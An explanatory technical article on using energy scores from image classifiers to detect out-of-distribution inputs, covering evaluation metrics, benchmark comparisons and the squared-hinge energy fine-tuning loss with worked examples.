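# Energy scores for detecting out-of-distribution inputs, and the training objectives that push and pull them

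## What an outlier detector must do, and what energy is

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising inputs that do not resemble a machine-learning model's training data. An in-distribution (ID) input comes from the same distribution as the training data. An OOD input, or outlier, comes from a different distribution and usually belongs to none of the classes the model was trained to recognise, such as a photograph of a car given to an animal classifier.

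One way to detect outliers is to compute a single number, the energy, from a classifier's raw outputs. It tends to be low for familiar inputs and high for unfamiliar ones. Liu, Owens and colleagues proposed this score in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (2020), and also trained networks to widen the energy gap between the two groups. Others have since designed more training objectives with the same aim. Most of this work, like the examples below, concerns image classifiers.

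### Why a classifier always names a class

A classifier for cats, dogs and horses has three outputs, and none of them stands for "something else". For any image, the last layer of the network gives each class a raw number, its logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by dividing the exponential of each logit by the sum of all the exponentials.

Suppose a classifier gives a photograph logits of 5 for cat, 2 for dog and 1 for horse. Their exponentials are 148.41, 7.39 and 2.72, which add up to 158.52. Dividing each by that total gives probabilities of 93.6%, 4.7% and 1.7%. The probabilities always sum to 100%, so even for a photograph of an aeroplane, the classifier splits all the probability among cat, dog and horse.

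This does no harm if the test data come from the same distribution as the training data, which *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues, 2021) calls the closed-set assumption. Outside a laboratory the assumption often fails, and the probabilities may not show it. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a cat-dog classifier that receives a picture of an aeroplane. If the picture contains features that separate cats from dogs, the classifier can assign it to one of them with high probability, although an aeroplane looks like neither.

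Softmax confidence is the probability of the top class, 93.6% in the example. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits and found an average softmax confidence of 91%. They attributed this to the softmax's exponential, which turns small differences between logits into large differences between probabilities. But confidence still tended to be lower on outliers than on ordinary test images, so they proposed using confidence as a baseline score for detection. It is still the usual point of comparison.

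A threshold turns a score into a detector. Inputs on the ID side of the threshold pass to the classifier, and the detector flags the rest. Liu and colleagues set the threshold from ID data alone, so that a high fraction of ID inputs pass. This is practical because nobody knows in advance which outliers will turn up.

### Measuring a detector

Accuracy is a poor measure of an outlier detector. If one input in a hundred is an outlier, a detector that accepts every input is right 99% of the time but catches no outliers. Most papers use two other measures.

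FPR95 is the share of outliers that the detector accepts as ID when its threshold accepts 95% of ID inputs. Take 100 ID images and 50 outliers, with softmax confidence as the score. If 95 of the ID images have a confidence of at least 0.60, the threshold is 0.60. If 20 of the 50 outliers also reach 0.60, FPR95 is 40%. A lower FPR95 is better. With a score unrelated to the input, the detector would accept outliers and ID images at the same rate, so its FPR95 would be about 95%.

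AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, doesn't require choosing a threshold. It equals the probability that a random ID input scores as more familiar than a random outlier, with ties counting half. Suppose three ID images have confidences of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and two outliers have 0.7 and 0.5. The ID image has the higher confidence in five of the six possible pairs of an ID image and an outlier (the exception is 0.6 against 0.7), so AUROC is 5/6, or about 83%. Chance is 50% and perfect separation is 100%.

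Both measures depend only on the order in which a score ranks the inputs. If we square every confidence in the last example, the ID images have 0.81, 0.64 and 0.36, the outliers have 0.49 and 0.25, and the same five pairs are still ranked correctly. In the FPR95 example, the threshold would move from 0.60 to 0.36, and the same images would pass. More generally, Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues (2022) proved in *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* that two scores have the same AUROC on every possible pair of distributions if and only if one is a strictly increasing function of the other, and in that case they also have the same FPR95.

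In the noise experiment, Hendrycks and Gimpel measured an AUROC of 90% for telling pure noise from real digits, even though the network's average confidence on the noise was 91%, because its confidence on the digits was mostly higher still. Similarly, adding 100 to every energy a network produces would change neither measure. Good results on these measures are therefore no evidence that energies are at any particular level, which matters for training objectives that aim at fixed levels.

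Papers differ on which group counts as "positive", so readers should check this before comparing results. The convention above uses ID inputs, but *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a widely used benchmark, uses outliers. Its similarly named measure is therefore the share of ID inputs wrongly flagged when the detector catches 95% of outliers. The two measures are not interchangeable, but AUROC is the same under either convention.

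### Near outliers, far outliers and the standard datasets

Zhang and colleagues noticed that earlier work had no formal definition of "out-of-distribution" and supplied one. Roughly, nearly all of the outlier distribution must lie where the training distribution has almost no probability. For example, a car is an outlier for a dataset of animals. They don't count a blurred photograph of a dog as an outlier, because its label is still "dog" and they want the classifier to recognise it.

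Researchers further divide outliers by resemblance. Near outliers closely resemble the training data, and far outliers plainly do not. The usual test material for both comes from a handful of public image collections:

- CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training and 10,000 test images, each 32 by 32 pixels and in colour, in ten classes such as airplane, bird and truck.
- CIFAR-100 has the same number and size of images, spread over 100 classes.
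- SVHN consists of house numbers cropped from Google Street View, and its test set has 26,032 images.
- Textures has 5,640 photographs of surfaces and patterns in 47 categories.
- Places365 has photographs of scenes in 365 categories.

For a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues treat CIFAR-100 as near. Both datasets show specific objects, and they share a visual style because they are subsets of one larger collection. MNIST (handwritten digits), SVHN, Textures and Places365 are treated as far. They also removed 1,305 Places365 images whose content overlapped with the CIFAR classes. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) still uses this grouping.

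Near outliers are usually harder to detect. *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) tests a detector built on CLIP, a model that matches images with text. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar set, the detector has an FPR95 of 37.26% on CIFAR-100 (near) and 0.00% on MNIST (far). But "near" and "far" describe the pictures, so near outliers are not always harder. With softmax confidence as the score, Zhang and colleagues measured an average AUROC of 88.03% on near outliers and 90.73% on far outliers for a network trained on CIFAR-10. For a network trained on CIFAR-100, the order reversed, with 80.27% on near and 77.76% on far.

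Li and colleagues think that part of the difficulty cannot be removed. They trained a network on three CIFAR-10 classes (airplanes, cats and trucks) and tested it on dogs. The network's internal features for dogs overlapped heavily with those for cats, since nothing in its training had required it to tell the two apart. A score based on distances between features reached an AUROC of only 53.7%. Logits are a function of those features, so a score computed from logits cannot recover a distinction that the features don't contain. Li and colleagues also object more broadly that such scores measure whether a classifier's outputs are unusual, not whether the input came from another distribution. The AUROC figures above, well over 50%, suggest that unusual outputs are often a usable proxy for out-of-distribution inputs, but both energy and softmax confidence still rely on that proxy.

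### Energy-based models

The word "energy" comes from statistical physics. Liu and colleagues trace its use in machine learning to Boltzmann machines, the subject of a 1985 paper by David Ackley, Geoffrey Hinton and Terrence Sejnowski. A Boltzmann machine is a network of simple units in which each state of the whole network has an energy. In *A Tutorial on Energy-Based Learning* (2006), LeCun, Chopra and colleagues later used the idea as a common framework for many kinds of model, including ordinary classifiers.

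In that framework, an energy function assigns a number E(x, y) to each pairing of an input x with a possible answer y. A low number means x and y fit together well. To classify an image, the model computes the energy of every label and returns the label with the lowest energy. The tutorial also covers detection by threshold. For example, a face detector can compare the energy of the label "face" with a cut-off, provided training makes this energy rise as the image looks less like a face.

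Energies come in arbitrary units. An energy of −7 from one network has no fixed meaning for another that someone trained separately. To obtain probabilities, LeCun and colleagues use the Gibbs distribution, which for a finite set of labels is

p(y | x) = exp(−E(x, y)/T) / Σ_k exp(−E(x, k)/T)

Here the sum runs over all labels k, and T is a positive constant called the temperature. The denominator is the partition function. Its logarithm, multiplied by −T, is the free energy of the input:

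E(x) = −T · log Σ_k exp(−E(x, k)/T)

The free energy has no label in it. It condenses the energies of all the labels into one number for the input. (The 2006 tutorial writes its free energy without the minus sign, so high and low trade places there.)

### The energy of a classifier

An ordinary classifier fits this scheme without any change to the network. Let the energy of a label be minus its logit, E(x, y) = −f_y(x), and set T to 1. The Gibbs distribution then becomes the softmax function, and the free energy becomes

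E(x) = −log Σ_k exp(f_k(x))

From here on, "energy" means this quantity. For the photograph with logits 5, 2 and 1, the exponentials add up to 158.52, so E(x) = −log 158.52 = −5.07, using the natural logarithm. The largest logit dominates the result. With three classes and a top logit of 5, the energy must lie between −5 and −6.10, and it equals −6.10 when all three logits are 5.

Subtracting 4 from every logit leaves 1, −2 and −3. The class probabilities are still 93.6%, 4.7% and 1.7%, but the energy rises from −5.07 to −1.07. Adding the same number to every logit is called a logit shift. Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues (2019) pointed out in *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model* that a shift makes no difference to the normal use of a classifier, so the overall level of the logits can carry information about the input itself.

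They used that freedom to define a probability density over inputs, p(x) = exp(−E(x))/Z. The constant Z is a second partition function. The sum inside E(x) has only one term per class, but Z is an integral over every possible input, which no one can compute for images. Ranking inputs doesn't require Z, because it is the same for every x. Sorting inputs by energy therefore sorts them by p(x) in reverse, and AUROC and FPR95 depend only on that order. A more serious problem is that ordinary classifier training never fits p(x) to the data, and Grathwohl and colleagues had to add a separate training term to do so. We therefore need experiments to tell whether an ordinary classifier's energy tracks familiarity better than its softmax confidence does.

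In statistics, "energy distance" is a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, computed from average distances between points sampled from each. It does not use logits and is unrelated to E(x).

### Pushing down and pulling up

LeCun and colleagues describe training as shaping an energy surface. A good loss "pushes down" on the energy of the correct answer and "pulls up" on the energies of wrong ones. Both are usually necessary, because if a loss only pushes down, many networks can minimize it by giving every answer the same low energy. The energies then don't distinguish correct answers from wrong ones. They call this a collapsed solution.

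Cross-entropy, the standard loss for classifiers, pushes down the energy of the correct label with a force of 1 and pulls up the energy of every label, including the correct one, with a force equal to that label's current probability. If the photograph with logits 5, 2 and 1 does show a cat, the net push on the energy of "cat" is 1 − 0.936 = 0.064, while the pulls on "dog" and "horse" are 0.047 and 0.017, which also add up to 0.064. The push and pulls balance because cross-entropy depends only on the gaps between logits. The logit shift therefore leaves the loss unchanged, even though it changes E(x), which depends directly on the logits' common level.

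In the 2006 tutorial, training pushes and pulls on the energies of different labels for a single input, whereas training for outlier detection does the same to the free energies of different inputs. It lowers E(x) on ID images and raises it on auxiliary outliers, which are collected for training and need not resemble those the detector is later used on. In most versions, the pushing or pulling stops once the energy passes a set margin.

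## Reading energy from an ordinary trained classifier

The simplest way to use energy requires no new training. Liu and colleagues took a classifier already trained with cross-entropy, ran each test image through it once and computed E(x) from the logits. They treated any image whose energy exceeded the threshold as an outlier. The score has no settings to tune, and the classifier keeps its accuracy because its weights don't change.

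"Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection" (2020) offered energy as a drop-in replacement for softmax confidence and gave two theoretical reasons to prefer it: ordinary training lowers the energy of familiar inputs, and energy follows the probability density of the inputs. Both hold only under certain conditions, and later benchmarks are less favourable to energy than the 2020 experiments were.

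### What softmax confidence leaves out

Both scores come from the same logits. If f_max is the top logit, the logarithm of softmax confidence is

log(softmax confidence) = f_max(x) − log Σ_k exp(f_k(x)) = f_max(x) + E(x)

For the photograph with logits 5, 2 and 1, this gives 5 − 5.066 = −0.066, which is the logarithm of 0.936.

Liu and colleagues argue that adding the top logit to the energy, which gives the log of softmax confidence, hides useful information. Familiar inputs tend to have a high top logit and a low energy, so the two partly cancel. The sum equals the energy computed after shifting all of an image's logits so that the largest is zero, which removes any information about the image contained in their overall level.

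The paper's example runs a network trained on CIFAR-10 on two images, one from CIFAR-10 and one of a house number from SVHN. The softmax confidences are nearly equal, at 1.0 and 0.99, but the energies are −11.19 and −7.11. By the identity above, the top logits must be about 11.19 and 7.10, so nearly all of the energy gap comes from the gap between top logits. The example shows that energy can separate two inputs with nearly the same confidence, but one hand-picked pair can't show how often this happens.

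The identity also has a less welcome consequence. Rearranged, it reads

−E(x) = f_max(x) − log(softmax confidence)

The energy is close to minus the top logit when one class has nearly all the softmax probability, and lower when the probability is spread across several classes. For a given top logit, a less confident prediction therefore scores as more in-distribution. For example, three logits of 5 give a lower energy than logits of 5, 2 and 1. This effect can lower the energy by as much as the natural logarithm of the number of classes, which is 2.3 for ten classes and 6.9 for a thousand.

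On CIFAR-10, energy performs about as well as the top logit alone. *Revisiting Energy-Based Model for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Wu, Ye and colleagues, 2024) reports an average AUROC of 90.00% for energy and 89.90% for the top logit.

### Does ordinary training lower the energy of familiar inputs?

Liu and colleagues argue that training must lower E(x) on in-distribution data because cross-entropy pushes down the energy of the correct label, and that label dominates the sum inside E(x). We can work out when this is right with a small calculation.

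Suppose that gradient descent could change an image's logits directly, with no network in between. A small step of size η raises the logit of the true class y by η(1 − p_y) and lowers the logit of every other class k by ηp_k, where p_k is the current probability of class k. Raising logit k by a small amount lowers the energy by p_k times that amount. Adding up the contributions gives

change in E ≈ −η (p_y − Σ_k p_k²)

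If the three class probabilities are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, their squares add up to 0.54. The energy then falls by η(0.7 − 0.54) = 0.16η if the first class is the true one. It rises by 0.34η if the second is true and by 0.44η if the third is.

The sum of squares is a weighted average of the probabilities, so it can't exceed the largest of them. The energy therefore falls whenever the true class has the highest probability, unless all the classes are exactly tied, in which case it doesn't change. When another class has the highest probability, the energy usually rises, but it can fall. For example, with probabilities of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25 and the second class true, it falls by 0.005η.

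Suppose the classifier's probabilities are accurate, so that among many images with probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the first class is correct for 70%, the second for 20% and the third for 10%. The average change in energy over these images is then −0.7 × 0.16η + 0.2 × 0.34η + 0.1 × 0.44η, which is zero. The same is true for any set of accurate probabilities. Roughly speaking, ordinary training lowers the average energy only while the classifier is right more often than its probabilities imply.

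A modern network usually ends up classifying almost all of its training images correctly, so the claim mostly holds for them. But the downward push on energy weakens as the network grows more confident. With two classes at probabilities 0.99 and 0.01, where the first is the true class, the energy falls by only about 0.01η.

A real network also differs from this calculation because it uses the same weights for all images. A training step that lowers the energy of cats may lower the energy of aeroplanes too, and with no aeroplanes in the training data, no term in the loss keeps their energy high. Lowering the energy of familiar images therefore doesn't guarantee the energy gap between familiar and unfamiliar images that detection needs.

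### Energy as a density

The second reason is based on the density that Grathwohl and colleagues defined from a classifier's logits, p(x) = exp(−E(x))/Z. For a fixed network, Z is constant, so ranking images by energy ranks them by this density. Liu and colleagues conclude that energy scores are "provably aligned with the density of inputs". Fine-tuning changes Z along with the weights, which complicates some of the training objectives described later.

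That is true of the density the network defines, but cross-entropy doesn't ensure that this density resembles the distribution the training images came from. Shifting all of an image's logits by the same amount leaves the loss unchanged, even if the amount differs from image to image. Suppose we add 2E(x) to every logit of image x. Each image keeps its class probabilities, and the classifier keeps its loss and accuracy, but the energy becomes E(x) − 2E(x) = −E(x). The energy of the photograph with logits 5, 2 and 1 would change from −5.07 to +5.07. Every ranking by energy would reverse, so an AUROC of 91% would become 9%.

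The loss therefore does not determine the level of the logits, but the optimiser partly does. The last layer has one weight vector per class, and the cross-entropy gradients for these vectors sum to zero, so plain gradient descent never changes the vectors' sum. Most training recipes also use weight decay, which shrinks all weights and draws that sum towards zero. The same applies to the bias terms. An image's logits then average close to zero, whether or not the image is familiar, and differences in energy come from how widely the logits spread around that average. A large spread suggests that the image contains features the classifier has learned to use, which may well be a sign of familiarity but is not an estimate of density.

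One reviewer of Liu and colleagues' paper suggested removing the arbitrary level by using log-probabilities instead of logits. But then every image would have an energy of zero, and the score couldn't distinguish between them, because the exponentials of the log-probabilities are the probabilities, which always sum to 1.

### Why a model trained for density did worse

Another reviewer noted a discrepancy between the energy score of Liu and colleagues and an earlier outlier score, log p(x), which Grathwohl and colleagues had computed with their Joint Energy-based Model (JEM). Since log p(x) is minus the energy, shifted by a constant, the two scores should have the same AUROC. But with CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution set, JEM's log p(x) reached only 67% on SVHN, against 91% for the energy score. The figures were 67% and 87% on CIFAR-100, and 75% and 78% on CelebA, a set of celebrity faces.

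There is no contradiction in the mathematics. The constant drops out when we compare images within one network, whereas these figures come from two networks with different training. Liu and colleagues used cross-entropy alone. Grathwohl and colleagues added a second term, which fits the density as follows:

1. Start from random noise, or more often from an image generated earlier in training.
2. Change its pixels in 20 small steps towards lower energy, with a little random noise at each step.
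3. Adjust the weights to lower the energy of real training images and raise the energy of the generated ones.

Explicitly fitting the density of the data made outlier detection worse, which suggests that an ordinary classifier's energy does not detect outliers by approximating that density.

Difficult training may be part of the explanation. Grathwohl and colleagues report that their runs regularly diverged and had to be restarted, and Liu and colleagues call the objective unstable. But the JEM network had clearly learned to tell the two datasets apart, since its softmax confidence reached 89% on SVHN. Another score from the same energy surface reached 83%. It measures how steeply log p(x) changes when the pixels change, because Grathwohl and colleagues reasoned that a genuine sample should lie in a broad region of high density and not on an isolated spike.

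Density may also be a poor guide to whether an image is familiar. Glow, a model designed to compute exact densities, had an AUROC of 5% on SVHN after training on CIFAR-10, so it nearly always gave SVHN's house numbers a higher density than CIFAR-10 images. Elflein (2021), in *Out-of-distribution Detection with Energy-based Models*, cites earlier findings that models of Glow's type learn low-level features common to many image datasets. He found that energy-based models without further additions were no better than other density models on most datasets. *On Out-of-distribution Detection with Energy-based Models* (2021) reports that supervision, such as training with class labels, significantly improves detection of natural outliers.

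JEM's samples fit this explanation. The 100 generated images with the highest density were all cars. Within each class, high-density images had a centred object on a white background, and low-density images had colourful backgrounds. On test images of a single colour, log p(x) scored 51%, about chance level.

On the same network and the same house numbers, Liu and colleagues measured a higher AUROC for softmax confidence (91.89%) than for energy (90.96%).

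### The 2020 results

The main experiments used a WideResNet, a convolutional network with wide layers, and six sets of outliers: Textures, SVHN, Places365 and three other sets of scene photographs (LSUN-Crop, LSUN-Resize and iSUN). With CIFAR-10 as the familiar set, Liu and colleagues measured an average FPR95 of 33.01% for energy and 51.04% for softmax confidence. With CIFAR-100, the figures were 73.60% and 80.41%. They later added a network trained on SVHN, where energy again did better, at 13.83% against 22.52% for softmax confidence.

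Energy compared well with more complicated detectors on CIFAR-10. ODIN, which raises the softmax temperature and slightly alters each image before scoring it, had an FPR95 of 35.71%. A detector based on Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an image's internal features lie from those of the known classes, had 37.08%. On CIFAR-100, the Mahalanobis detector did much better than energy and ODIN, with an FPR95 of 54.04%.

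The CIFAR-10 network's average AUROC rose from 90.90% to 91.88%, a much smaller improvement than in FPR95, and AUROC fell on two of the six outlier sets. On Textures, energy improved FPR95 from 59.28% to 52.79% but lowered AUROC from 88.50% to 85.22%. On SVHN, FPR95 improved from 48.49% to 35.59% while AUROC fell by almost a point. The two metrics can disagree because AUROC covers all thresholds, not just the one used for FPR95. On Textures, the thresholds that accept more than 95% of ID images cannot account for the whole drop in AUROC, so energy must also do worse at some stricter thresholds.

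Liu and colleagues also varied the temperature T in the energy formula, since ODIN's results had suggested that a high temperature helps. But FPR95 rose as they increased T from 1 to 1,000, so they recommend T = 1. They explain that a high temperature evens out the predictions and makes the scores harder to distinguish.

As the temperature T approaches zero, the energy approaches minus the largest logit. For very large T, it approaches a constant minus the average logit. At T = 1,000, the photograph with logits 5, 2 and 1 has an energy of about −1,000 × log 3 − 2.67, or −1,101.3. If training leaves the average logit near zero for every image, the score at a high temperature is nearly the same for every image and carries little information.

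### Why later benchmarks reverse the FPR95 ranking

In the tables of Wu and colleagues, energy looks considerably worse. They used ResNet-18, a smaller convolutional network, in versions trained by the makers of the OpenOOD benchmark. For CIFAR-10, they list an average FPR95 of 48.24% for energy and 37.21% for softmax confidence, although the AUROCs are almost equal, at 90.00% and 89.83%. The FPR95 ranking reverses even on the three outlier sets that both papers use:

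| Outliers, with CIFAR-10 as the familiar set | Liu and colleagues: softmax confidence | Liu and colleagues: energy | Wu and colleagues: softmax confidence | Wu and colleagues: energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 48.49 | 35.59 | 25.82 | 35.12 |
| Textures | 59.28 | 52.79 | 34.96 | 51.82 |
| Places365 | 59.48 | 40.14 | 42.47 | 54.85 |
| Average over each paper's full list | 51.04 | 33.01 | 37.21 | 48.24 |

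The most likely reason is that the two papers use the name FPR95 for different quantities. Liu and colleagues count the outliers accepted as in-distribution, whereas OpenOOD counts the in-distribution images wrongly flagged as outliers.

Wu and colleagues don't say which group their threshold is based on, but their figures for existing methods appear to come from OpenOOD. Their AUROCs for softmax confidence have exactly the near and far averages that Zhang and colleagues published. If so, 48.24% is the share of familiar images that an energy detector would reject when set to catch 95% of outliers.

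The two measures can differ widely. Suppose 100 ID images have energies between −11 and −9, while 90 of 100 outliers have an energy of −5 and the other ten have an energy of −12. A threshold that accepts 95 of the ID images also accepts the ten low-energy outliers, so FPR95 in the 2020 sense is 10%. To catch 95 of the outliers, the detector must flag every image with an energy of −12 or higher. That includes all 100 ID images, so FPR95 in OpenOOD's sense is 100%.

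OpenOOD's version of the measure therefore depends on the outliers that look most familiar to the classifier. Its threshold is strict, letting through only 5% of outliers, and the 2020 figures for Textures already implied that energy does worse than softmax confidence at some stricter thresholds. Energy could have done worse in 2020 too if Liu and colleagues had used this measure.

The convention may not explain everything, because the networks also differ and Wu and colleagues use near outliers (CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet) instead of the LSUN and iSUN scenes. Computing both measures on one network would show how much is due to the convention and how much to these other differences.

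Energy has a slightly higher AUROC in both papers, and the choice of convention doesn't affect AUROC. The difference on CIFAR-10 is 0.98 points in the 2020 paper and 0.17 in the later tables, and on CIFAR-100 it is 4.03 and 1.55. Neither score has the best AUROC in the later tables. Among methods that leave the network unchanged, the best average on CIFAR-10 is 92.19%, achieved by measuring the distance to the nearest training images in the network's feature space.

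### Larger networks

Current comparisons mostly use ImageNet-1K, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports that the energy score of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet-1K has an AUROC of 90.63% on iNaturalist, a far set of plant and animal photographs. AUROC is lower on the near sets, at 79.70% for NINCO and 72.08% for SSB-hard.

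Gursoy and Mansard (2026), in *TriScore*, tested four networks on the same five outlier sets. ResNet-50 and RegNet are convolutional, while ViT-B/16 and Swin-T are transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. The table gives the AUROC for four of the scores they compared:

| Score | ResNet-50 | RegNet | ViT-B/16 | Swin-T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 80.63 | 87.13 | 79.78 | 81.53 |
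| Top logit | 83.02 | 91.86 | 75.92 | 80.23 |
| Energy | 82.68 | 92.09 | 70.70 | 77.27 |
| GEN | 83.31 | 92.83 | 83.82 | 84.97 |

Energy performs better than softmax confidence on the two convolutional networks but worse on the two transformers, by nine points on ViT-B/16. Swapping one score for the other without checking could easily make the detector worse.

The difference between energy and the top logit helps explain this. That difference, r, is minus the logarithm of the softmax confidence, so it is zero when the classifier is certain and grows with doubt. When energy is signed so that higher means more familiar, it equals the top logit plus r. The top-logit score omits r, and softmax confidence ranks images by −r alone. On ViT-B/16, the AUROC is 70.70% for energy, 75.92% for the top logit and 79.78% for softmax confidence, so adding r evidently hurts detection on that model.

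*Out-of-Distribution Detection with Adaptive Top-K Logits Integration* (2025) uses a similar decomposition to compare more networks. The best score was softmax confidence on ResNet-50d, energy on MobileNetV3 and the top logit on a Swin Transformer. But in Gursoy and Mansard's figures, softmax confidence beats the top logit on Swin-T. So even the type of network doesn't reliably predict which score will work best, perhaps because different versions of a network are trained differently.

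GEN is a generalised entropy computed from the class probabilities, so shifting all the logits equally does not change it. It discards the logits' overall level, which Liu and colleagues wanted to keep, yet it beats energy on all four networks. Its AUROC is also slightly higher in Wu and colleagues' tables, by 0.30 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.08 on CIFAR-100. The level of the logits can help, as the pair of images showed, but a detector that uses all the class probabilities well can apparently do without it.

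### Changing the score and keeping the network

Several methods try to improve on energy without retraining. Some alter the activations just before the network's last layer. ReAct clips them, and SCALE rescales them. Gursoy and Mansard's results for these methods vary widely between networks. SCALE has an AUROC of 88.94% on ResNet-50, six points above plain energy, but 66.97% on ViT-B/16, almost four points below it. ReAct scores nearly seven points above energy on ViT-B/16 but more than eight points below it on RegNet.

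TriScore, Gursoy and Mansard's own method, addresses a different weakness, which is that some classes receive larger logits than others on ordinary images even when the evidence for them is no stronger. It averages the logit vectors of up to 5,000 ID images, subtracts that average from each test image's logits, and computes the energy of the result. Unlike a logit shift, this gives each class its own correction, which is the same for every image.

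Suppose the average logits are 2, 0 and 0. An image with logits 5, 2 and 1 and another with logits 2, 5 and 1 both have a raw energy of −5.07. Subtracting the averages leaves the first with 3, 2 and 1 and an energy of −3.41, and the second with 0, 5 and 1 and an energy of −5.02. The second image now looks more familiar than the first because its logit of 5 is further above the average for that class.

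Grathwohl and colleagues found that JEM's log p(x) clustered around a different average for each class, which suggests that such offsets exist. But removing them did not help on its own. Averaged over the four networks, the corrected energy had an AUROC of 81.27%, compared with 81.82% for plain energy. Gursoy and Mansard therefore treat the corrected energy as one part of a detection method rather than a replacement for plain energy.

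TriScore combines the energy score with two other signals from the same network. One estimates how small a change in the network's internal features would erase the top class's lead over its closest rivals. The other measures how much the class probabilities change when the image is flipped or slightly cropped. TriScore expresses each signal in standard deviations from its average on ID images and gives the most weight to the signal that is most unusual for a given image. On unaltered images, seven of the 15 existing methods compared had a higher average AUROC than TriScore, including GEN and the top logit. TriScore does better on images deliberately altered to fool the classifier.

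Energy uses all the logits, while the top-logit score uses only the highest. Experiments in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Adaptive Top-K Logits Integration* suggest that some positions in the ranking, such as the second or third highest logit, separate outliers from familiar images while others do not, so the paper proposes a score that includes only the positions that help. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* proposes another logit-based score, LogitGap, which had the best average among the methods the paper compared on ResNet-50.

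Energy can also be combined with information that the logits may not show. *Energy-Aware NECO* (2026) does this for networks that assign a class to every pixel of an image. It pairs energy with NECO, a score based on the geometry of the network's features, because a pixel's features can point in a familiar direction while its logits are still unusual. The two scores have different scales, so the method subtracts from each its average on ID images and divides by its standard deviation. This keeps the score with the larger numbers from dominating the combination. The step would make no difference for energy alone, since it preserves the order of the pixels.

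## Fine-tuning with two margins: the squared-hinge energy loss

Ordinary training includes no outliers, so any energy gap between in-distribution (ID) and out-of-distribution images is a by-product. In their 2020 paper, Liu and colleagues trained for this gap directly. They briefly fine-tuned a trained classifier with a loss that lowers the energy of ID images and raises the energy of auxiliary outliers. The method builds on Outlier Exposure, which uses outliers to change the class probabilities.

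### Outlier Exposure

In *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018) fine-tuned classifiers on ID images and auxiliary outliers together. They kept the usual cross-entropy for ID images and added a term for outliers, with a weight of 0.5, that is smallest when the classifier gives every class the same probability. They took the outliers for the CIFAR classifiers from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of small web pictures, after removing images that also appear in CIFAR.

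Fine-tuning for ten epochs (passes through the training data) raised the AUROC of softmax confidence from 89.3% to 97.8% on CIFAR-10 and from 73.1% to 87.9% on CIFAR-100. The training outliers did not have to resemble the test outliers. For example, fine-tuning a house-number classifier with natural photographs as outliers made it better at detecting emojis. The variety of the outliers mattered more than their number. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, outliers from 30 CIFAR-100 classes worked better than outliers from ten, but using more than 30 classes hardly helped. Using 50,000 of the Tiny Images worked nearly as well as using the whole collection.

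When Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 this way, detection improved on most sets of outliers but not on MNIST, probably because handwritten digits are so unlike natural photographs. The classifier also lost more than 10% of its accuracy on images that show familiar classes in an unfamiliar form, apparently because it had been trained for high uncertainty on a broad set of outliers.

The outlier term in Outlier Exposure depends only on the gaps between logits. For the photograph with logits 5, 2 and 1, a gradient step on this term would lower the logit for cat by 0.603 and raise those for dog and horse by 0.287 and 0.316, each multiplied by the step size and the term's weight, so the changes add up to zero. With ten logits, the term is at its minimum whether they all equal 0 or all equal 20, but the energy is −2.30 in the first case and −22.30 in the second. Outlier Exposure therefore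 does not control the energy of an outlier, which makes it an indirect way to train a detector that uses energy as its score.

### The energy-bounded loss

Liu and colleagues replaced the equal-probability term with two terms that act on the energy itself. The full objective is

L = cross-entropy + 0.1 · L_energy

L_energy = average over ID images of max(0, E(x) − m_in)² + average over outliers of max(0, m_out − E(x))²

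An ID image adds to the loss only when its energy is above m_in, and an outlier only when its energy is below m_out. The amount added is the squared distance between the energy and the margin. The two terms are called squared hinges because a hinge is a function that is zero up to some point and then rises in a straight line.

The best margins in the paper's appendix are m_in = −23 and m_out = −5 for CIFAR-10, and −27 and −5 for CIFAR-100. The CIFAR-10 image and the house number from the previous section had energies of −11.19 and −7.11 before fine-tuning. With the CIFAR-10 margins, the image is 11.81 above m_in, so its penalty is 11.81², or about 139.5. The house number is 2.11 below m_out, so its penalty is 2.11², or about 4.5. Multiplied by the weight of 0.1, these penalties add about 13.9 and 0.4 to the loss.

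The familiar image has by far the larger penalty because its energy is well above the target of −23. With ten classes, reaching that target requires a top logit of at least 23 − 2.30 = 20.70, and this image's top logit is about 11.19. An outlier reaches its target once its energy is above −5, which requires every logit to be below 5.

The two margins divide the energy axis into three parts:

| Energy | Force on an ID image | Force on an outlier |
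|---|---|---|
| Below −23 | None | Up |
| Between −23 and −5 | Down | Up |
| Above −5 | Down | None |

The loss is zero for ID images with energies below −23 and for outliers with energies above −5. Between these two margins, it pushes the energies of ID images down and those of outliers up. The penalty is even larger for an image beyond the other group's margin, such as an ID image with an energy of −2. If an image could plausibly come from either group, the upward and downward pushes balance at an energy somewhere between the margins.

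### Which logits move

As before, suppose that gradient descent could change the logits directly. The energy falls at a rate of p_k, the probability of class k, as logit k rises, so the chain rule gives the effect of one step. With the weight of 0.1 included, and leaving out the step size,

- for an ID image above m_in, logit k rises by 0.2 · (E(x) − m_in) · p_k;
- for an outlier below m_out, logit k falls by 0.2 · (m_out − E(x)) · p_k.

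The energy terms move all the logits of an image in the same direction, and the top logit moves furthest. The changes add up to 2.36 for the CIFAR-10 image and −0.42 for the house number. In both cases nearly all of the change falls on the top logit, because its class has nearly all of the probability. Cross-entropy's changes always add up to zero, so only the energy terms push the average logit up or down.

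The two hinge terms also affect the class probabilities. The top logit changes fastest, so predictions become less confident on outliers, whose logits fall, and more confident on ID images, whose logits rise.

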